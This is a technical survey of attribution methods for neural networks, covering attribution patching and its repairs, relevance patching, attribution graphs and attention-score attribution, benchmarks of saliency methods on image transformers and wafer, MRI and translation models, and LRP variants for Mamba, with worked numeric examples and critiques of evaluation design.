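Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up from 2022, gives an example with GPT-2 Small. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The measured output $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the kind of contrast that Yin and Neubig use. The experimenter runs both prompts and stores all the activations. Then the experimenter runs one prompt $x$ again, overwrites the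 activation $n(x)$ of one component with its value $n(x')$ from the other prompt, and records

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \,\big|\, n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

Nanda did this for the *residual stream*, the vector that the residual connections carry forward for each token. In the early layers, the information about who gives the bag was at the second mention of the name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

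Each component takes a forward pass of its own. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with a first-order estimate:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. Nanda estimates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position separately. He adds that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch large components first and subdivide only those that matter.

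If $n(x')$ is zero, the formula gives Gradient×Input with a minus sign, so attribution patching is Gradient×Input with a different baseline. I would call it a **direct port**. The baseline comes from a real prompt, so there is no need to choose between a mask and a padding token to represent missing text. However, the scores explain only the difference between two prompts. Both of Nanda's prompts should be completed with a name, so the parts of the network that detect this get scores at or near zero.

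Nanda derives the formula as a linear approximation to activation patching, and Kramár and colleagues also credit two papers from 2016 and 2017 with suggesting the expansion. The sources don't show that the formula came from work on saliency maps. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) used the formula to search for *circuits*, the parts of a network responsible for a particular task. They report that it outperformed existing automated methods that rely on activation patching.

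### When the softmax is saturated

Suppose the last token attends to "Mary" with a score of 8 and to "John" with a score of 0, so the attention weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The value vector of "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference per unit of weight, and the value vector of "John" subtracts 4, so the head contributes 3.997.

Now we patch in the key of "Mary" from another prompt, which lowers its score from 8 to −2. The weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the head's contribution falls to −3.05, so the true effect is −7.04. Attribution patching multiplies the derivative at the original score, $8 \times 0.9997 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.0027$, by the score change of −10, and estimates an effect of −0.03.

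| Method | Score changed from 8 to −2 | Score changed from −2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −7.04 | 7.04 |
| Attribution patching | −0.03 | 8.40 |
| Attribution patching with the softmax recomputed | −7.04 | 7.04 |

In the opposite direction, the estimate is only 19% too large because the softmax isn't saturated at −2. An attribution patching score can therefore depend heavily on which prompt is used to compute the derivative.

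The last row shows the repair by Kramár and colleagues. They compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}} = \big(a_{\text{patched}} - a\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

The repair is exact here because the head's output is linear in its attention weights and nothing follows the head. In a real network, the later layers still introduce errors. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

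LRP's treatments of attention don't solve this problem. Holding the attention weights constant gives the key a score of exactly zero, and AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same local derivative that failed in the example.

### Effects that cancel

Gradient estimates also fail when a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

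For this case, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop. It runs one backward pass for each of the $L$ layers, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by $L-1$. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The result is $(10 + 10\times 0.1)/11 = 1$. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron no longer looks unimportant.

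Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of three badly underestimated neurons that GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

They call the method with both repairs AtP\*. On Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, they counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them by activation patching. This measure penalizes missed components more than false alarms, which the confirmation step removes. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, including patching random groups of components, and the repairs improved it further. For attention components, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement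 in their main example. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

The tests used only a few sets of prompts because measuring the true effects takes so much computation. Kramár and colleagues also give a statistical check that patches random groups of the remaining components to put an upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

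### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought LRP into this line of work. The borrowing is explicit. Eberle is also a co-author of the rules by Ali and colleagues, and Nanda is a co-author of the RelP paper. Relevance patching keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\rho(n).$$

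LRP would multiply the coefficient by the activation to get the activation's relevance. Outside attention, the rules match LibraGrad's. They treat normalization denominators and activation gates as constants, and they pass half the gradient to each branch of the two-branch feed-forward products in Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

The paper also lists the rule that holds attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it on any of their models, so ordinary gradients still pass through the softmax.

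They tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's, in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for attribution patching (AtP) and RelP:

| Model | Feed-forward output: AtP | RelP | Attention output: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
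| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It raises the average correlation across models from 0.48 to 0.93 for feed-forward outputs, from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream and from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs. The gain for attention outputs comes mostly from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. On the other six models, the two methods differ by at most 0.032.

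The normalization rule probably explains much of the improvement. Nanda had already found that attribution patching works well for small activations, such as the output of a head, and poorly for the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite his explanation that the residual stream has large activations and passes through LayerNorm, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

A simplified normalization that divides a vector by its length shows why treating the length as a constant can work better than using the true derivative. Suppose the output is the first entry after normalization, and the patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The output falls from 1 to 0, but its derivative with respect to both entries is zero at (1, 0), so attribution patching estimates no change. Holding the length constant at 1 gives the correct estimate, −1. This method is exact whenever the two vectors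 have the same length, which may be roughly true when two prompts differ only in the order of the names. It fails when the patch only stretches the vector. For example, replacing (1, 0) with (2, 0) doesn't change the output, but holding the length constant gives an estimated rise of 1.

The results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where no RelP correlation exceeds 0.622. The test also omits AtP\* and the scoring of queries and keys, where a saturated softmax causes errors most directly.

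They also looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits' components were features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few active features. Circuits found with RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as circuits found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

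RelP is a **port with choices**, since the user picks the LRP rules for each kind of layer.

### What attribution graphs hold constant

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar linearization to connect features to one another. They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of features that approximates the outputs of the feed-forward layers with only a few active at a time. They used features rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They then replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder and, for a given prompt, added its reconstruction errors back as constants, so the substitute model gave exactly the original output.

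An *attribution graph* then shows how tokens and features influence later features and the output. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature and $h_t$ the input to a target feature before its activation function, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

This is Gradient×Input between two features. The derivative treats the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the feed-forward outputs as constants. Every remaining path from source to target consists of fixed matrices, so the edges add up exactly to the target's input. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2, a head attends to its token with weight 0.9, and the head's matrices turn one unit of the source into 1.5 units of the target's input. The edge is $2\times 0.9\times 1.5 = 2.7$. If another feature caused the attention weight to be 0.9,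 the edges don't include that effect.

Ali and colleagues had held the same two transformer quantities constant in 2022 to conserve relevance down to the input, whereas Ameisen and colleagues did so to make interactions between features linear. Ameisen and colleagues describe fixing attention patterns as a standard approach and trace it to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021), which separates where a head attends from what it moves. The two groups seem to have reached the same linearization separately, though checking for shared authorship and citations can't rule out an indirect influence.

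The sum is exact for one prompt at its actual activations, but the substitute model may respond differently from the original when those activations change. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect on later features. When they disturbed the activations of both models, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. They suspect that the constant normalization denominators cause much of the error in the size of the responses.

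A more basic problem is that attribution graphs treat attention weights as constant, so they don't explain why the model attended to a particular word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless. The same gap left "but" without credit in the review sentence.

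### Attributing the attention scores

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention scores. Before the softmax, a score is a product of a query and a key. If the vector that supplies the query is a sum of feature directions $u_i$ with activations $c_i$, and the vector that supplies the key is a sum of directions $v_j$ with activations $d_j$, we can multiply out the product:

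$$s = \sum_i\sum_j c_i\,d_j\;u_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,v_j .$$

Biases and reconstruction errors add further terms of the same kind. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The method attributes the whole term to the pair, so it doesn't have to divide the product between its factors as LRP does. However, the number of terms grows with the product of the two feature counts. This is a **new rule** by the standard used here, because the older methods assigned each score to a single part.

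The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer. Each edge then spans one layer and splits into a contribution from each head, but they lost the linear treatment of the feed-forward layers that had made the original edges exact.

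For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the heads that mattered most, roughly 3–10% of all heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. These interventions are much better evidence than the maps alone, but they cover only a handful of prompts that the researchers chose.

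In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A query and a key get a high attention score when their features align in one of these parts.

Explaining a position's score doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. In the saturated example, the weight on "John" rose from 0.0003 to 0.88 while its own score stayed at 0, entirely because the score of "Mary" fell. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, including negative terms, but they have to identify by hand which other positions matter.

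## Tests of the methods across architectures

Most comparisons so far come from researchers proposing one of the methods they tested, and usually cover a few similar models. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released a preprint that applies 13 existing methods to eight image classifiers, using the same images and settings throughout. They wanted to know whether a method that does well on a convolutional network also does well on transformers.

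### Thirteen methods on eight image models

One of the eight models is ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The other seven are transformers, but only ViT-B/16 has a class token that attends to every patch. The rest change how attention works:

- Swin-B computes attention within local windows, which shift from layer to layer.
- PVT-v2 shrinks the set of keys and values.
- MaxViT-S combines attention within small blocks and attention across a sparse grid.
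- MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolution.
- EfficientViT, in two sizes called B1 and B2, uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a cheaper formula.

Six of the methods use gradients: saliency, Gradient×Input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over random baselines. Another four are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, rollout and AttnLRP. The last three, occlusion, RISE and LIME, use only the model's outputs. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image, and LIME hides groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs.

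The 1,000 images come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness, localization, stability, how concentrated the maps are, and running time. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per map on average, rollout 41, AttnLRP 57, integrated gradients 480 and occlusion 11,000.

The first localization test measured how often a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. This test is easy because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. The second test measured the share of a map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline, and a random map gets 0.18. Only six methods have outline scores.

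| Method | ResNet-50: box | ResNet-50: outline | ViT-B/16: box | ViT-B/16: outline | EfficientViT-B2: box | EfficientViT-B2: outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
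| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.94 | – | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Rollout | – | – | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | – |

Grad-CAM is the best method on ViT-B/16 by the box test, and rollout is barely better than chance. Grad-CAM does less well on the outline test. On Swin-B, it has a perfect box score of 1.00 but places only 51% of its total attribution inside the outline. No method places more than 60% inside the outline on any model, and VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

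The outline scores also make Grad-CAM++ look better on ViT-B/16. Its box score of 0.49 is worse than chance, but its outline score of 0.44 is the second best on that model. Much of its map lies on the object even when the map's highest point doesn't.

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 in both tests, even though the model has a 7 × 7 grid of features for it to use. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid. On 20 images, they found that feature strength varied about half as much between positions as in Swin-B.

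To measure how well the results transfer, they ranked the methods on each model by box score and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, on a scale where identical rankings would give 1 and shuffled rankings about 0.

Linear attention seems to cause much of this disagreement. In the published outline scores, which cover six methods, the rankings of methods on the six models without linear attention have an average correlation of about 0.79 with each other, but about −0.19 with the rankings on the two EfficientViTs. The box scores for the same six methods and six models give an average correlation of only 0.57, so the easier test also makes transfer look worse than it is. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that Grad-CAM's good performance on convolutional networks carries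 over to most of these transformers.

Rollout runs only on ViT-B/16 because it needs a class token. AttnLRP doesn't need one, but its published software has no rules for the kinds of attention in the other six transformers and would apply generic rules instead. Nishankar and colleagues left out AttnLRP's scores for those six models because a bad result might only reflect the generic rules, not AttnLRP itself.

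This gap looks easier to close than rollout's. Windowed attention still consists of a softmax and products, for which AttnLRP has rules, and DynamicLRP works from single operations instead of whole layers. Linear attention has no softmax, so it would need a rule for passing relevance through the formula that replaces it.

### Why Grad-CAM++ became unstable

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++ counts some positions more than others when it computes that weight. For position $(i,j)$ in channel $k$, with $Y$ for the class score, the coefficient is

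$$\alpha^{k}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}} .$$

The denominator can come close to zero, so a tiny change in the image can reverse the sign of a very large coefficient. For example, if the second derivative is 1, the coefficient is 100 when the sum is −1.99 and −100 when the sum is −2.01.

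Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes a near-zero denominator likely. Every patch influences the class score through the same softmax, so the sum has many terms with different signs and can cancel the first part of the denominator. With attention in local windows, they expect the sum to have few terms and the denominator to stay well away from zero. Plain Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it never divides by derivatives.

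They checked this on 100 images by making small random changes to each one and recording the largest change in the map. The two methods ran on the same code except for the weighting formula. Lower is better:

| Model | Grad-CAM, median | Grad-CAM++, median | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Blank or constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 523 | 12 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 | 0.77 | 11.5 | 78 |
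| Swin-B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0 |

The instability on ViT-B/16 is real, but the comparison with Swin-B is weak evidence for the explanation. On ViT-B/16 the features come from just before the last attention step, because patches have no gradient after it. On Swin-B they come from the end of the network, where the model only averages them and applies a linear classifier. The second and third derivatives are therefore zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the software must be computing the weights in some other way. A fair test of the explanation would take the features from the same place in both networks.

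The choice of software and layer also affects plain Grad-CAM. Its average instability on ViT-B/16 is 1.94 in the main results and 0.27 in this smaller test. The audit of published Grad-CAM maps found that many papers don't report these details.

### Faithfulness scores close to chance

The main faithfulness measure in the benchmark did not distinguish between the 11 methods that run on every model. It replaces 224 randomly chosen pixels, records the fall in the class score, and repeats this 20 times per image. For a good map, the total score the map gives the replaced pixels should correlate with the fall in the class score. Nishankar and colleagues found average correlations between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method and model. A test for consistent differences between the methods gave p = 0.57.

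These settings were unlikely to give a clearer result. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each trial changes less than half a percent of the image. With 20 trials, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero by about 0.23. The actual scores varied between images by 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance alone would produce. The near-zero averages therefore reflect the test's settings rather than the quality of the methods.

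A second faithfulness measure removes pixels in order of their attribution scores, 448 at a time. On ViT-B/16, RISE did best with 0.089, AttnLRP scored −0.025 and rollout came last with −0.120. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055).

AttnLRP's poor score is surprising because the method had by far the best result on the same type of model in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. Two differences between the tests probably contributed. The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it. Its description of AttnLRP also applies the plain $\varepsilon$-rule to linear layers and omits the γ-rule, which had produced nearly all of the method's gains on images.

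Stability scores can also mislead, because a method that produced the same map for every image would score perfectly. Rollout was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.090, but its maps were almost flat.

The benchmark also uses only one random seed. Its models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so some of the differences between them may come from size. With only eight models, the average ranks of two of the 11 methods must differ by at least 5.34 for the difference to be significant.

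The sample may also be smaller than stated. The preprint reports a sample of 1,000 images for every result, yet all 33 box scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88. About half should be odd hundredths with 1,000 images, whereas a sample of 50 can only produce even ones. If these scores come from 50 images, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06.

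### What replaces the missing pixels

Two other studies from 2026 found that the replacement for removed pixels can decide which method wins a perturbation test.

In May, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared explanations for classifiers that sort silicon wafers into eight defect patterns and a class for wafers with no pattern. Each image is a 64 × 64 pixel map of which chips on a wafer failed. The study trained four small models from scratch, three times each. It used rollout to explain ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM to explain Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks.

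In a deletion test that set pixels to zero, rollout averaged 0.211 and Grad-CAM between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better). The next table shows results for one trained copy of each model, including RISE as a method that works the same way on all of them:

| Model and usual method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
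| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

Rollout falls from first place to third when pixels are blurred instead of set to zero. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero removes the chip. Blurring mixes the pixel with its neighbours, which may leave a compact cluster of failed chips recognizable. This hurts rollout most because its maps pick out such clusters. Zero seems the better replacement on wafers, but in a photograph it would put black spots on the object.

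RISE beats both methods on every model, though it needs 4,000 forward passes per image. Its scores are nearly the same for all four models, so the large gaps in the first column come mainly from the explanation methods rather than from differences between the networks.

The study attributes rollout's lead to its use of attention weights, which the model uses to move information. It supports this by reporting that Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, no better than the 0.480 for a random order. But the printed Grad-CAM map for this model is blank, as we would expect if Grad-CAM read the patch vectors after the last attention step. If the other maps were blank too, the score only shows that Grad-CAM was applied to the wrong layer.

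The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. The models were pretrained on ImageNet and had to tell defective objects from good ones. Among the usual methods, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 had the best deletion score, 0.413, and rollout had the worst, 0.770. Yet rollout's maps overlapped most with the annotated defects, scoring 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM. RISE now did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used it.

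In September, Poolpol and colleagues examined the choice of replacement more directly on their breast MRI classifier. They ran the same deletion test on 116 scans, removing patches in four ways. The first two replaced the patch with black or white, using values outside the range of any test scan. The third used the lowest value in each scan, and the fourth blocked attention to the patch.

| Method | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention blocked |
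|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All the scores for black patches are close to one third, the average confidence we would expect from a three-class classifier if its output no longer depended on the scan. The first few black patches probably make the input so unlike the training data that the prediction breaks down, after which the order of removal hardly matters.

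Blocking attention separates good patch orderings from random ones much better. Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled option because it adds no unusual values to the scan. But a model trained on complete scans must still classify from a few remaining patches, so blocking attention reduces the mismatch with its training data without removing it.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout do best with all four replacements, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. Small gaps also deserve little weight here because two of the paper's tables give different deletion scores (0.412 and 0.445) for GMAR, the rollout variant with weighted heads, with attention blocked.

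### Resolution and scale of the maps

Heatmaps from different methods often have different resolutions, which affects every test that ranks pixels. On the wafer images, the last feature map of Swin-Tiny has only 2 × 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map has just four values before it is enlarged. Rollout on ViT-Tiny produces a 16 × 16 grid. Only the finer map lets a deletion test remove a small cluster of failed chips early, so some of rollout's advantage on these images may come from its resolution.

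For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S all end in a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A map this coarse can easily have its peak inside a large box, but much of it will fall outside the object's outline. This helps explain why Grad-CAM looks so much better in the box test. Nishankar and colleagues warn that their measure of concentration favours coarse maps, so they don't use it to judge quality.

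However, finer maps aren't always better. On MVTec AD, the industrial study tried RISE with masks of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells. The deletion scores for ViT-Tiny were 0.656, 0.989 and 0.914, so the coarsest masks did best. The finer masks were tested on only 50 images instead of 200.

The outline test also has a weakness, because it depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their order. Suppose an object covers 20% of an image, and a map gives 2 to each pixel of the object and 1 to every other pixel. A third of the total then lies on the object. Squaring all the scores raises that share to one half without changing the ranking of the pixels. VarGrad averages squared deviations, so it exaggerates contrasts in much the same way, which may explain some of its lead over SmoothGrad in the outline test.

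### Attribution maps as hints for a translation model

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, March 2026) tests attribution methods without removing anything. It measures how much attribution maps help another model imitate the model that the maps explain.

They started with a trained translation model, the teacher. For each sentence, an attribution method scored how much every source word contributed to every word of the teacher's translation. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and used the maps to adjust its attention scores. At test time the student received a new sentence with its map and had to produce the teacher's translation. They compared eight methods:

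- Three of the methods use the size of the gradient, Gradient×Input and integrated gradients at the word embeddings.
- GradientSHAP is the same method as in the image benchmark.
- DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network instead of gradients.
- A second version of Gradient×Input uses the last layer of the encoder.
- Attention weights are averaged over all layers and heads.
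- Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the vectors at other positions change.

These are the BLEU scores for German to English when the student multiplied its encoder's attention scores by the maps:

| Map given to the student | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 54.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 |
| Gradient×Input, embeddings | 66.5 |
| Gradient size | 66.6 |
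| Integrated gradients | 67.3 |
| Gradient×Input, last encoder layer | 70.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 74.2 |
| Attention weights | 75.4 |

Random maps made the student perform worse than having no maps, at least when it had to match human translations, so the maps that helped must contain information about the sentences. Attention weights ranked first in this test but did poorly in most of the perturbation tests. One reason may be that this test measures how useful a map is to another transformer, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

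Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to predict each method's maps from the source sentence and its translation. The better it identified the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word, the more that method had helped the student, with correlations across methods of about 0.88 to 0.97. This is evidence that the test favours maps that a transformer can easily reproduce, so a faithful map with a more complicated pattern could do badly.

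The maps also reveal part of the answer. Each one has a column for every word of the finished translation, so it provides the student with the translation's length and the source words that matter at each point.

Other details of the design affected the ranking. The researchers reduced each word's vector to its length, which removed the signs from the gradient methods' scores. The two versions of Gradient×Input differ by 3.5 points only because they use different layers. With mBART, a larger teacher, the attention weights concentrated on the last source word. On human translations from German, adding these maps to the student's attention scores lowered its BLEU score from 26.1 to 25.0, while adding Value Zeroing maps raised it to 43.4.

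Where the student received the maps mattered even more. In cross-attention, most of the maps made its translations worse. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the student sometimes produces a word other than the expected one, after which the map's columns no longer match its output.

### Reuse in state-space models

State-space models have no attention layers, so they offer another test of how widely the attribution rules apply. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state-space model that matched or beat strong transformers on several kinds of data, with computing time that grows linearly with input length.

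Instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, the model keeps a running state, which it updates as it reads. In the form that *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes for Mamba-2, we can write the main steps as

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde x_t b_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t, \qquad z_t = y_t \odot g_t .$$

The state $H_t$ keeps a fraction $a_t$ of the old state and adds new content $\tilde x_t$ through $b_t$. The vector $c_t$ reads from the state, and the gate $g_t$ scales the result. The model computes all of these quantities from the input, so what it retains depends on the input.

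If we substitute the first equation into itself repeatedly, we get something that looks like attention:

$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} \big(a_{s+1}\cdots a_t\big)\,(b_s\cdot c_t)\;\tilde x_s .$$

The coefficient of $\tilde x_s$ acts as an attention weight. These weights don't come from a softmax, so they can be negative and needn't sum to 1. Researchers can still extract and analyse them like attention maps.

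Relevance propagation is again difficult because the network multiplies quantities it has computed from the input. For a text with one token, the output is $\tilde x\,(b\cdot c)\,g$. If each of the four factors were proportional to the input, the Gradient×Input scores would add up to four times the output, just as they add up to twice the output for a product of two such factors.

*MambaLRP* (2024) adapted LRP to Mamba with three rules. It holds the input-dependent parameters of the state update constant, which makes the update a linear layer. It also holds the gate inside the SiLU activation constant, as LibraGrad later did in transformers. At the output gate, it splits the relevance equally between the two branches. All three rules have precedents in work on LSTMs and transformers.

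Like constant attention, it also gives a word no credit for changing how much other words count. Suppose the state is a single number and the model reads "thin", "but" and "superb". The word "thin" sets the state to −4, "but" adds nothing and keeps a tenth of the state, and "superb" adds 2 and keeps everything. The final state is −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. With the decay held constant, the three words get −0.4, 0 and 2, so "but" gets no credit even though the final state would have been −2 without it.

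*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends DeepLIFT to VMamba, a version of Mamba for images that reads the patches in several directions. As in DeepLIFT, the scores add up to the difference between the class score for the input and the class score for a reference input. The method adds new rules for products, including one for the three factors that determine what enters the state. This rule treats all three at once, which avoids the dependence on multiplication order that the leave-one-out comparison showed in AttnLRP's equal split.

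Using a reference can also give "but" some credit. Suppose the reference for the step that processes "but" has a state of 0 and a decay of 1. The actual state is −4 and the actual decay is 0.1, so the product changes from 0 to −0.4. Changing only the state would give −4 and changing only the decay would give 0, so the remaining 3.6 comes from changing both. If a rule splits this joint effect equally, the state gets −2.2 and the decay gets 1.8, and the decay's credit can go to "but". But if the reference decay were 0.1, the decay would get nothing, so the credit the word receives depends on the user's choice of reference.
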